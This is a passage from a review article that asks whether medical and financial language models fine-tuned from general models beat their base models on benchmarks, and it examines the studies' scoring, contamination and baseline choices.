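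Financial work differs from its benchmarks in similar ways. A FinQA question comes with the page that contains the answer, whereas an analyst has to find the right filing, notice if the company has restated last year's figures, and decide which ratio matters. Much of the work also can't be graded when it is done. A bank that uses a model to help approve a five-year loan may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

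## Do adapted medical models beat their base models?

Most recent small medical models beat the general models they started from on exam-style questions, usually by several points. On tasks drawn from hospital records, the results are mixed, even for the same model. A general model released a little later often beats the adapted one on both kinds of test.

### Thirteen small models on eight benchmarks

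In the broadest comparison of small matched pairs, Ren and colleagues tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion weights against their base models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B). They also tested two newer general models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B, which none of the 13 medical models was built on. The eight benchmarks, all multiple choice, were MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, parts of two hard general tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), a set on rare diseases, the specialist-level MedXpertQA, and JMED, a Chinese set based on clinical cases.

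Twelve of the 13 medical models had a higher average than their base models, by 2 to 10 points. BioMed-R1 8B gained the most relative to its base model, 19%, and MedGemma 4B gained 17%. ClinicalGPT-R1 scored 11 points lower than its base model, apparently because its developers had released damaged weights. When Ren and colleagues asked it how to stop a cough, it repeated its advice several times, then went on to a question about the sodium-potassium pump and a problem in set theory.

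The table shows some of the pairs, with accuracy in percent before and after adaptation. The last column is a test on hospital records.

| Medical model | Base model | Average of eight benchmarks | JMED (Chinese) | MR-Bench (hospital records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | 35.3 → 41.7 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| m1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 → 59.8 | 58.0 → 50.0 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
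| Med42-v2 8B | Llama 3 8B | 51.3 → 54.0 | 42.2 → 42.4 | 29.9 → 41.7 |
| AlphaMed 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 59.0 | 42.5 → 29.4 | 28.5 → 37.1 |
| BioMed-R1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 61.3 | 42.5 → 40.4 | 28.5 → 39.7 |
| MedS³ 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 58.5 | 42.5 → 41.4 | 28.5 → 43.3 |
| None | Qwen3 8B, unadapted | 66.0 | 66.8 | 43.6 |

Some of these gains are probably overstated, because Ren and colleagues used each medical developer's own prompt and answer parser when available. The gains are also uneven. BioMed-R1 gained 25 points on MedQA but less than one on PubMedQA, where the model finds the answer in an abstract.

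An average across benchmarks can hide losses on one of them. On JMED, six of the nine Llama-based models scored lower than their base models, and AlphaMed lost 13.1 points despite gaining 18.7 on MedQA. Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to training data that are mostly in English. That is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because m1 lost 8 points even though its base, Qwen2.5, handles Chinese well. JMED also has more answer options than a normal exam, to make guessing harder, so a model adapted to four-option exams might do badly on it in any language. Since the other seven benchmarks are in English, a Chinese hospital that chose a model by its average could end up with one worse than the free general model it came from.

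Qwen3 8B, which has no medical training, has the highest average of any model. A version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering averages 62.5% and also beats all 13 medical models, most of which are about twice its size.

### From exam questions to hospital records

Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench to test decisions closer to those doctors make on a ward. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised intensive care patients, and they prepared them as follows:

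1. Draw 250 complete hospital admissions at random from each of four time periods, so that the test spans changes in guidelines and approved drugs.
2. Take the coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions for each admission, drop the rarest codes, and have GPT-4o shorten the long official names.
3. Have GPT-4o extract four things from the clinical notes: the history of the present illness, past medical history, allergies, and medicines on admission. Leave out the discharge summary, which would give away the treatment.
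4. Write questions with eight options, of which more than one can be correct.

There are two tasks. In Medication Imputation, the model sees the patient's diagnoses, procedures, notes and incomplete prescription list, and chooses the missing drugs. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact dangerously with the right one. In Procedure Selection, the model picks the procedures the patient had, and the wrong options are procedures from other patients.

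The test also has weaknesses. The answer key is whatever the hospital did, although another drug might have been just as good. Hospitals also usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the model gets information a doctor wouldn't have on the first day. But the questions come from real patients, and nobody wrote them to have a neat answer.

On MR-Bench, MedGemma 4B scored 27% below its base model. Most of the loss was in Procedure Selection, where its score fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. Google's model card had reported a similar result, with the small MedGemma trailing its base on questions about patient records. All nine Llama-based models beat their base models, by 7 to 15 points, a relative gain of 23% to 52%.

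Much larger general models did better still. GPT-5 scored 64.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 61.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 58.9%, while no model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored above 43.6%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably grown.

### Why the base model and the training data decide the result

Llama 3.1 8B scores 28.5% on MR-Bench, and Qwen2.5 7B scores 40.4%. Medical training raised the Llama-based models to between 35% and 43%, about where Qwen2.5 already was, but barely changed Qwen2.5's score. The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe added 8.8 points to Llama and 0.6 to Qwen, and m1's training lowered Qwen's score by 1.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. Much of what a weak model gains from medical training therefore seems to be something a better general model already has. This could be medical knowledge, or just the ability to read a long record and pick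 several options when asked.

The training data matter too. Ren and colleagues suspect that the usual exam questions and model-written text teach little about real records. Even within exams, a gain can depend on what the developers trained on and how they scored it. Sudhi and colleagues provide a good example with a favourable headline. They used LoRA to fine-tune general models on the training questions of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and Qwen3 8B's average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.9%. These are the results behind it:

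| Question set | Did they train on its training questions? | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | 65.8% | 68.5% | 2.7 |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 62.5% | 64.4% | 1.9 |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 76.2% | 79.4% | 3.2 |
| Six MMLU medical subjects | No | 66.6% | 80.0% | 13.3 |

Sudhi and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 8B gained most on MMLU, the only one of their four question sets that played no part in its training. However, they scored MMLU differently. On the other three sets, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, so the wording of a reply couldn't affect the score. On MMLU, the model had to write the option exactly. Fine-tuning probably taught it to do that, so the gain may not show that medical knowledge carried over. Their average also counts the six MMLU subjects separately, so MMLU supplies six of the nine scores in the average and accounts for 8.9 of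 the 9.8 points gained. On the exams it had trained for, the model gained 2 to 3 points.

Other base models responded differently to the same training. On MedQA, Gemma 3 4B gained 7.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4. In this study, fine-tuning on exam questions helped most models a little and a few quite a lot.

### Cases outside the training data

Dorfner and colleagues chose test material that the medical models were unlikely to have seen. They used 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from *JAMA*, along with tasks on patient records such as summarising a patient's problems and assigning billing codes.

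The small OpenBioLLM scored 34 points lower than its base model on the NEJM cases, but at 70 billion parameters the gap nearly disappeared, with OpenBioLLM at 74.1% and its base at 74.6%. On the *JAMA* cases, the larger OpenBioLLM scored 66.4% and its base 65.0%. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the same amount of medical text changes a large model's weights less, so the model loses less of what it had already learned.

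But the two 70B models were level only on multiple choice. When they had to list a patient's current problems from a clinical note, OpenBioLLM 70B was much worse at identifying the right medical concepts, with an F1 of 17.7 against 29.1 for Llama 3 70B. On questions about information missing from a patient's record, Llama 3 70B handled 91.7% correctly and OpenBioLLM 70B 62.9%. The journal version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), reports a greater tendency to hallucinate as a finding about medical models in general. That generalisation is a bit strong, because one of the medical models, JSL-MedMNX, did better than its base model on the missing-information questions.

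Three other things make the losses look worse than they are. Meditron 7B got only 4.9% of the NEJM cases right, well below chance, so it was mostly failing to produce a readable answer. The testers compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, while Jeong and colleagues used version 0.1 in their audit, so some of BioMistral's 9-point loss may come from improvements to Mistral itself. The headline about medical models also omits that Med42 70B beat the chat version of Llama 2 70B by 13 points on the NEJM cases.

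Dorfner and colleagues also suggest that supervised fine-tuning does less damage than continued pretraining, but their results don't support this very well. OpenBioLLM 8B, which they list as having had only supervised fine-tuning, fell further below its base model than any other model whose base they tested.

Some other evidence against adapted models is weaker still. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general models with eight medical ones and concluded that the general models did better. But the medical group included tools for simplifying text and a model for finding medical terms in Chinese, which were not designed to answer exam questions. The closest to a matched pair was Llama 3 8B and Medical-Llama-3-8B, where the general model led by 3.8 points on MedMCQA, 2.5 on MedQA and 0.8 on PubMedQA.

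### One model, many verdicts

MedGemma appears in more of these studies than any other medical model, so it is the best one to compare across tests. Two more studies, neither in English, are also useful here.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave models running entirely on local machines the complete records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Experts had written 1,664 questions and answers about them, such as whether a patient had received treatment before surgery. In the other study, *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the models had to find and label medical terms in Japanese clinical text, first with no training on the task and then after both models in each pair had received the same fine-tuning.

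| Test | Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options (Ren and colleagues) | 4B | 46.2 | 59.7 | +13.5 |
| Average of eight benchmarks (Ren and colleagues) | 4B | 44.0 | 51.6 | +7.6 |
| MR-Bench, medication | 4B | 23.7 | 21.4 | −2.3 |
| MR-Bench, procedures | 4B | 50.4 | 32.4 | −18.0 |
| Finnish records | 4B | 72.6 | 74.5 | +1.9 |
| Finnish records, weights compressed to 4 bits | 4B | 66.9 | 74.0 | +7.1 |
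| Finnish records | 27B | 92.7 | 92.1 | −0.6 |
| Japanese terms (F1), no task training | 27B | | | +1.8 |
| Japanese terms (F1), after equal fine-tuning | 27B | 90.7 | 90.8 | −1.0 to +0.7 across three training runs |

The small MedGemma is clearly better than Gemma at exams but much worse at choosing procedures for real patients. The two are about the same at looking things up in a Finnish record, where the 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

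Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered Gemma 4B's score on the Finnish records by almost 6 points and MedGemma 4B's by only half a point. Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked each question in two wordings, and MedGemma 4B gave matching answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% for Gemma 4B. Medical training may therefore have made the small model more robust, which would matter to a clinic running a compressed model on cheap hardware. The 27B pair didn't show the same benefit, since MedGemma gave matching answers 94.0% of the time and Gemma 96.3%.

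Buskila's 6.8-point gain on MedQA falls in the middle of this table. Quoting any one of these numbers as the effect of MedGemma's training leaves out most of what we know about that effect.

UltraMedical, a Llama 3.1 8B model, gained 12.4 points on MR-Bench. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on two tests of medical jargon, which medical training should help with.

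### The case for adaptation

The strongest recent evidence that adapted medical models beat their base models comes from *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Six were recent medical models, including three versions of MedGemma and two of the Chinese model Baichuan, and they beat their general counterparts on almost every benchmark. The scoring accepted the option letter, the option's text or both, so a model didn't gain much just by learning a format.

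Warner and colleagues left out older medical models as badly outdated, which probably explains much of the contrast with the audit by Jeong and colleagues. Medical training does seem to have improved, but at least one of Warner and colleagues' comparisons doesn't isolate its effect, because Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers and the base model they compared it with doesn't. General models held the top seven places on the tests with a fixed answer. Baichuan-M3, the best medical model, came eighth on those tests. It did very well on open-ended tasks for a model that a hospital can run itself, coming third behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

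Adaptation has also worked where general models have seen little relevant text. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining on 7.3 million medical documents filtered from a large German web collection. They then blended each adapted model's weights with the original's to recover its ability to follow instructions. On four sets of German medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, Mistral 7B from 49.7% to 56.5%, and Mistral Small 24B from 71.9% to 74.9%. The 7B gains are too large to be chance, but the 3-point gain at 24B might be, given standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score. The unadapted 24B model still beat both adapted 7B models, so a hospital with a large enough graphics card would do better with the 24B model, adapted or not.

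Hospital notes are even harder for general developers to get than German medical text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes experiments on notes from the MIMIC database with T5, an older and much smaller family of models. After fine-tuning to judge whether a statement follows from a clinical note, the 220-million-weight T5 scored 81.8%, while a version first trained further on the notes scored 85.2%. A 770-million-weight T5 trained from scratch on the notes matched or slightly beat a general T5 with 3 billion weights on all three tasks tested. Those tasks also came from MIMIC, so the training text was about as close to the test as it could be. But a hospital that trained a model on its own notes for use on its own patients would have the same advantage.

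Doctors may also prefer a small medical model's answers to a large general model's. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, expert reviewers compared an 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o on information extraction. They favoured the medical model on factual accuracy in 35% of evaluations and GPT-4o in 24%. The team that ran the study also developed the medical model, and it didn't compare the model with its base. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's usefulness than of what its medical training added.

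### The moving baseline

The base model in a matched pair may be a year old by the time anyone reads the results, and a hospital choosing a model today can pick a newer one. Switching to a newer general model can help more than medical training. In Ren and colleagues' results, the best medical training for Llama 3.1 8B added 9.8 points to its average on the eight benchmarks. Replacing Llama with Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size released about nine months later, added 14.5. On MR-Bench, the best medical training added 14.8 points and the switch added 15.1. On the Finnish records, MedGemma 4B scored 1.9 points higher than Gemma 3 4B, but plain Qwen3 4B scored 18.5 points higher.

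Qwen3 8B reasons before it answers and Llama 3.1 doesn't unless the prompt asks for it, which may make the comparison unfair as a test of medical training. A hospital can mostly ignore this difference if it can accept slower answers. Reasoning also can't explain the Finnish result, where Qwen3 4B never took more than 2.7 seconds to answer, too little time to reason at length.

Developers can adapt a newer base model too, as Google did with MedGemma 2, but the gain may not carry over. The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe lost nearly all of its effect on MR-Bench when it was applied to the stronger Qwen2.5 instead of Llama. Sudhi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B in under six hours on one graphics card, using about 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and gained 2 to 3 points on the exams they trained it for. Developers therefore have to measure the gain again on each new base model.

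The Japanese study contains a small example of the problem. The only medical model that lost heavily was Med42 70B, which trailed Llama 3.3 by 13.7 points with no task training. Med42's developers had started from Llama 3 and 3.1, so some of that gap may come from Meta's later improvements to Llama. After equal fine-tuning on the task, the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

Dorfner and colleagues argue that developers of general models have already trained on almost all the medical text that is free online, so more training on it adds little. They make an exception for data those developers can't get, such as copyrighted papers and a hospital's own records. If they are right, gains from training on private clinical notes are more likely to last than gains from training on public exam questions, which will probably shrink with each new general model.

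## Do adapted financial models beat their base models?

Adapted financial models usually beat their base models on narrow tasks that resemble their training data, such as judging the tone of a headline or choosing the accounting label for a figure. The gains shrink on longer and less familiar tasks, where some adapted models do worse than their base models. A newer general model often beats both. There is less evidence than in medicine, because few studies compare a financial model with its exact base.

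### BloombergGPT and its successors

BloombergGPT, the best-known financial model, has no base model to compare it with, so it can't settle the question. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a model with 50 billion weights and a training collection of about 709 billion tokens. About 51% of the collection was financial text, and the rest was general material such as web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. They mixed the two to get a model that excelled at finance and stayed competent at everything else. They reported that it beat existing general models by wide margins on financial tasks and matched or beat them on general ones.

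Bloomberg's private archive may have contributed less to that lead than the name suggests. Of the 363 billion financial tokens, 298 billion came from websites with financially relevant content. Company filings made up 2% of the whole collection, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up 0.7%. Other developers can also collect web pages and filings, so later general models were probably trained on much of the same material.

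Wang and colleagues report in *FinLoRA* that FinGPT surpassed BloombergGPT by applying LoRA fine-tuning to open general models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in about 15 hours for an estimated $15.50 of computing, compared with the $2.7 million reported for BloombergGPT.

### Labelling and tagging

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on 19 financial test sets before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama with LoRA and Gemini through Google's service. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of the sets, with an unadapted GPT-4o for comparison.

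| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 68.7 → 85.6 | 81.0 → 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Is this name a person, place or organisation? | 48.9 → 98.1 | 65.1 → 97.3 | 52.1 |
| Tagging figures in filings (FiNER) | 21.3 → 74.1 | 63.9 → 80.3 | 72.3 |
| Tagging figures, no training data from this set (FNXL) | 3.6 → 23.6 | 37.8 → 48.0 | 42.4 |
| Calculating a ratio from a tagged filing | 27.3 → 98.7 | 53.6 → 54.8 | 83.6 |
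| CFA Level I | 13.3 → 86.7 | 55.6 → 52.2 | 63.3 |
| CFA Level II | 19.5 → 88.3 | 56.7 → 51.1 | 55.8 |
| Average of all 19 sets | 37.1 → 74.7 | 59.0 → 71.1 | 63.4 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 36% across four versions of LoRA, by which they mean percentage points. The average score rose from about 37 to 73, a relative increase of about 97%. Gemini gained only 12 points on average, probably because it started 22 points higher.

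The tagging gains look the most solid. Listed companies in the United States attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings, using a standard called XBRL, which has thousands of labels, many with similar names. One test question quotes a Google filing that reports $2.0 billion of equity securities "under the equity method" and asks for the label. The base Llama model chose the label for a majority equity interest. After fine-tuning, it correctly chose the one for equity-method investments. A model is unlikely to work out the exact wording of such labels by reasoning, so training on examples helps. The benefit carried over only in part to FNXL, where the fine-tuned Llama still scored far below GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

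The near-perfect score for calculating ratios deserves more caution. Wang and colleagues generated their questions on tagged filings from five templates per question type, and used the same 150 filings by 30 companies for both training and testing. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports that they didn't generate this way, fine-tuning raised Llama's score for similarity to the reference answer only from 0.443 to 0.511. They attribute the difference to XBRL being cleaner than text scanned from PDFs. That may be right, but familiar templates would produce the same pattern.

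The exam results are the hardest to believe. Base Llama got 12 of 90 Level I questions right, which is worse than guessing, so it must have lost many points to the exact-match scoring. After training on at most 472 exam questions, it beat GPT-4o by 23 points at Level I and 32 at Level II. Gemini trained on the same questions and got worse on all four exams, including the one for accountants. If 472 questions could teach a model that much finance, Gemini should have learned some too. Llama probably learned the answer format, and some test questions may closely resemble training ones. Outsiders can't check because the questions haven't been released.

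### Choice questions and open questions

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote and collected 14,855 questions on finance, economics, statistics and operations management for *BizCompass*. Some test textbook knowledge and others imitate the work of analysts, traders and consultants. They compared Llama 3 8B with two versions fine-tuned on different public collections of financial instructions. The results below are for the finance questions. GPT-4o marked answers to the open questions, and the multiple-choice questions have a fixed answer key.

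| Question type | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned on Sujet-Finance (177,000 examples) | Fine-tuned on Finance-Instruct (500,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 38.9% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Several correct options | 14.6% | 27.0% | 11.2% |
| Questions on a table (mark) | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| Open questions (mark) | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.56 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps a model recall facts but does little for deeper reasoning. The Sujet-Finance results fit that conclusion, since scores rose 12 points on both kinds of choice question and hardly changed on the open ones. But they do not discuss the other result, in which fine-tuning on the larger collection of examples made the model worse on all four question types. With one success and one failure, the experiment is at least as much evidence about the choice of training data as about the limits of fine-tuning.

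Hao and colleagues tuned the settings that control randomness in the replies for Llama 3 8B, then used the same settings for every model. The fine-tuned versions may work best with different settings, in which case their measured gains are a little too low.

### Finding mistakes in documents

Checking a report for errors is closer to what a bank or auditor would pay for. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) test this with FinED-Bench, which they built from 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, that appeared after February 2025. They used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors, and five experts reviewed the results. Some errors need no expertise to spot, such as a date of 31 April. Others involve a wrong term, such as price-to-book ratio for price-to-earnings ratio, or a contradiction between distant passages, such as 10.9% growth in the text and 5.7% in a later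 table. The model must copy out the faulty sentence and name the type of error. They score the replies by F1.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base of the two financial models) | 9.9 |
| DianJin-R1 7B (financial) | 15.8 |
| Fin-R1 7B (financial) | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned on this task | 53.9 |
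| GPT-4o | 48.3 |
| Human reviewers | 63.6 |

The two financial models share a base, but DianJin-R1 scored 6 points higher than it and Fin-R1 scored almost 7 points lower. Fin-R1 found only 3% of the simplest errors, while its base found 11%, so its main fault was missing errors rather than raising false alarms. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on financial reasoning, which may have left it poorly prepared for a long list of quotations.

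DianJin-R1 still scores 24 points below Qwen3 8B, a general model of about the same size. Most of that gap comes from reasoning, since Qwen3's lead shrinks to 1.6 points when He and colleagues switch its reasoning off. But DianJin-R1 also reasons before it answers, so the fair comparison is with Qwen3's reasoning on. Reasoning also makes DianJin-R1's own 6-point gain over its base harder to interpret, because the base doesn't reason unless asked.

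Fine-tuning on the task itself worked better, raising Qwen3 14B by 10.7 points. He and colleagues made the training examples with the same pipeline as the test, and GPT-4o planted the errors in both. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to recognize the kind of errors GPT-4o plants, which would help less with accountants' mistakes. GPT-4o's own score could also benefit, since it was tested on errors it had planted.

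### Long financial statements

FinQA gives a model about 1,000 tokens of text and table. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it full balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements, about 16,000 tokens on average. Some of its questions ask for a single figure. Others ask for a table of about eight figures, covering several measures or periods, and the model scores nothing unless every figure is right. Each question comes in two versions, with and without the formula.

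| Model | One figure, formula given | Table, formula given | One figure, no formula | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 10.9% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Llama-Fin 8B | 10.2% | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| DianJin-R1 32B | 41.3% | 11.4% | 32.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (general) | 62.4% | 26.5% | 48.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 79.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% | 38.2% |

The scoring rule almost guarantees these zeros. A model that gets each figure right 90% of the time, independently, would complete an eight-figure table only about 43% of the time. At 10% accuracy, it would almost never do so. The single-figure scores are more informative, and they show that Fin-R1 and Llama-Fin can do this work occasionally but not reliably.

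Tong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the way developers train financial models, arguing that pretraining on unstructured financial text doesn't prepare a model for structured tables. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't test the base models of Fin-R1 and Llama-Fin, which might do just as badly. Input length may also have contributed. Llama-Fin started from Llama 3 8B, which Meta designed for inputs of about 8,000 tokens, half the average length in this test, so it may not have been able to use the whole statement.

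They do provide one matched comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 35B on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini and tested it without formulas. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 56.5% on single figures (about 41 more questions out of 483) and from 15.3% to 19.1% on tables (six more out of 157). But the same base model scores 12.5% on the same tables elsewhere in their results, so the 3.8-point table gain is not much larger than the 2.8-point difference between two measurements of the base model.

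### Predicting how the market reacts

Some financial models are meant to help investors, and a test of that needs real share prices. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *FinLoRA*) asked 13 models to read companies' quarterly reports and give each a score between −1 and 1 for how well the shares would do. They measured the result with a rank correlation, which works like this:

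1. Take all the companies whose reports reached the market on the same day, if there are at least five.
2. Rank them by the model's score.
3. Rank them again by their abnormal return, the change in the share price minus the change in the whole market.
4. For each company, let d be the difference between its places in the two rankings, and compute

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

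5. Average the result over all the days.

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model ranks five companies A, B, C, D, E and the market ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four companies are one place off, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. (If companies tie, they share the average of their places and the calculation uses the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Ties are common here, since the models gave only about five different scores a day.)

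Real values are far lower than 0.8. The highest value for the day the report reached the market was 0.077, from Qwen2.5 14B, and the highest for the next trading day was 0.057, from Qwen3 8B. Such a weak signal can be useful to a fund that spreads its money over thousands of positions, but it provides very little information about any one company.

Wang and colleagues found that the five financial models, as a group, beat the eight general ones on the day of the report by 0.006 to 0.013, depending on what else was in the prompt. By the next day the difference was between zero and 0.004, and none of the next-day differences was reliable. The same-day result is also less useful to an investor, because a daily return is measured from the previous day's close and part of it can come before anyone has read the filing.

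Even the same-day lead depends heavily on which general models are in the comparison. The weakest two were Mistral NeMo 12B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and none of the financial models started from either. The financial group's lead was largest when the prompt included the report and rankings of the company's accounts. By simple averages of the published scores, that lead was about 0.012, but it falls to 0.002 without the two weakest general models.

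Pairing each financial model with its own base, or the nearest one in the study, gives a more useful picture. These are the rank correlations for the same setting, before and after adaptation:

| Financial model | Compared with | Day of the report | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fino1 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.077 → 0.068 | 0.034 → 0.030 |
| Fin-o1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.063 → 0.070 | 0.057 → 0.033 |
| ODA-Fin-RL 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.063 → 0.072 | 0.057 → 0.038 |
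| Fin-R1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.056 → 0.058 | 0.028 → 0.029 |
| Llama-Fin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (its base was Llama 3 8B) | 0.038 → 0.056 | 0.013 → 0.010 |

Four of the five models did better than the comparison model on the day of the report, but four did worse on the next day. Fin-R1 matched its base model here, though it did worse than its base at finding errors. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests on the individual pairs, and look-ahead leakage could affect any of these models.

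The same study tested the models on forecasting next-quarter earnings per share. Llama-Fin was the only one of the 13 to beat the median analyst on more than half of the reports (52.5%), and it did so only when it was given the analysts' average in the prompt and asked to adjust it.

### One adapted model under four conditions

The most instructive matched pair of base and adapted models in finance comes from *FinVector-Market-4B* (Khaybullina, 2026), which used LoRA to adapt Qwen3.5 4B to eight financial tasks. In one, the model classifies a central bank's statement as hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates), dovish or neutral. In others, it writes an expression for a calculator or states how an economic shock would move different markets. Every answer must be in JSON, a text format that software can read.

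Khaybullina gave the base and adapted models the same 600 questions under two prompts. The first left the model to infer the required JSON layout, and the second specified it. Under the first prompt, the base model produced no valid JSON, and 280 of its 600 replies reached the length limit. Specifying the layout raised its valid replies to 91.3% without any training. A developer who had used only the first prompt would have attributed nearly all of the adapted model's performance to training.

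Large gains remained when the layout was spelled out, and Khaybullina then audited the measures used to calculate them. The table shows the scores in percent before and after each audit.

| Measure | Original scores, base → adapted | What the audit changed | Audited scores, base → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank statements, macro F1 | 77.4 → 62.3 | Same three classes for both models | 77.4 → 83.1 |
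| FinQA, exact answer | 14.7 → 40.0 | Only filings absent from training | 9.1 → 36.4 |
| Calculator expression | 48.0 → 82.7 | Only questions with consistent answers | 56.3 → 96.9 |
| Scenario labels | 20.1 → 89.5 | Only labels that state a direction | 40.3 → 78.9 |

The adapted model's loss in the first row is an artifact of the scoring. One of its 75 replies was unreadable, and the scoring program treated "unreadable" as a fourth class with an F1 of zero. Averaging over four classes instead of three cut the score by a quarter, from 83.1 to 62.3.

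Most of the adapted model's 69-point gain on the scenario score comes from a convention of the benchmark. Half of the 750 labels are always "conditional". The base model got none of those right and the adapted model got all of them, which accounts for 50 points. The other 19 points come from predicting the right direction more often, but a program wrote the labels that define the right direction.

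The FinQA audit found that 53 of the 75 test questions came from annual reports that also appeared in the training data, even though Khaybullina had kept questions about the same page together when splitting the data. On the other 22 questions, the base model got 2 right and the adapted model got 8. McNemar's test gives a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many questions only the base model got right, so the gain is probably real but far from certain.

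Khaybullina ran both models with reasoning switched off, and the base model might have closed some of the gap if it had worked through the sums first. The benchmark and the raw replies are private, so others can run the adapted model but can't repeat the test. Despite these limits, the gains on calculator expressions and on directions are large enough to be convincing. They show that a small model can learn a company's own procedures in about half an hour on one graphics card.

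### Better at the task, no better at finance

Several of these studies also tested whether a model that improved on its target task knew more finance in general, and mostly it didn't. The version of Qwen3 14B that He and colleagues adapted to find errors gained 10.7 points on that task, but its accuracy on other financial multiple-choice questions went from 73.9% to 73.1%. Tong and colleagues' model gained 8.5 points on single figures and less than one point on each of two broad Chinese tests of financial knowledge.

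Continued pretraining is supposed to fix this, since it gives the model facts and not just worked examples. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *TELLME*, tried to make it more effective by borrowing from research on how people study. They took 100,000 Bloomberg news articles, had GPT-4o-mini write three question-answer pairs for each, and trained general models to predict the articles and the answers but not the questions. They did the same with 100,000 medical paper abstracts. The questions deliberately go beyond the text, so an article on a French banking bill that restricts high-frequency trading might lead to a question about how such trading affects market volatility.

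Their headline gain of up to 23.6% in finance compares their version of Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 38.8 on three financial tests, with a more conventionally adapted version, which averaged 31.4. But the conventional training had lowered that model's score below plain Llama's 33.1. The gain over plain Llama is 5.8 points, or about 17%. Across four base models, the average gain over the base model is 3.2 points in finance and 0.09 in medicine, where the largest model lost 1.4 points.

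The four models gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points on MMLU's finance questions, the part of the evaluation that tests knowledge. Nearly all the rest of the financial gain came from labelling US Federal Reserve statements and a set of financial news headlines. On the Federal Reserve set, three Llama models of different sizes all scored 22.04 before adaptation, which suggests that each gave every statement the same label. Using all the labels is an improvement, but it isn't much evidence of financial knowledge.

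In the largest experiment on this question, which covered more than 200 fine-tuned models, training on a mixture of related financial tasks often worked better than training on the target task alone. A small model trained this way, Phi-3-Mini, could beat GPT-4o on financial benchmarks. Adding mathematics problems to the mixture also improved numerical reasoning in finance. But gains on the trained tasks did not necessarily bring broader financial knowledge or better complex reasoning. Fine-tuning therefore makes sense for a bank with one well-defined labelling job, but there is little reason to expect the same training to produce a general financial assistant.

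### How finance differs from medicine as a testing ground

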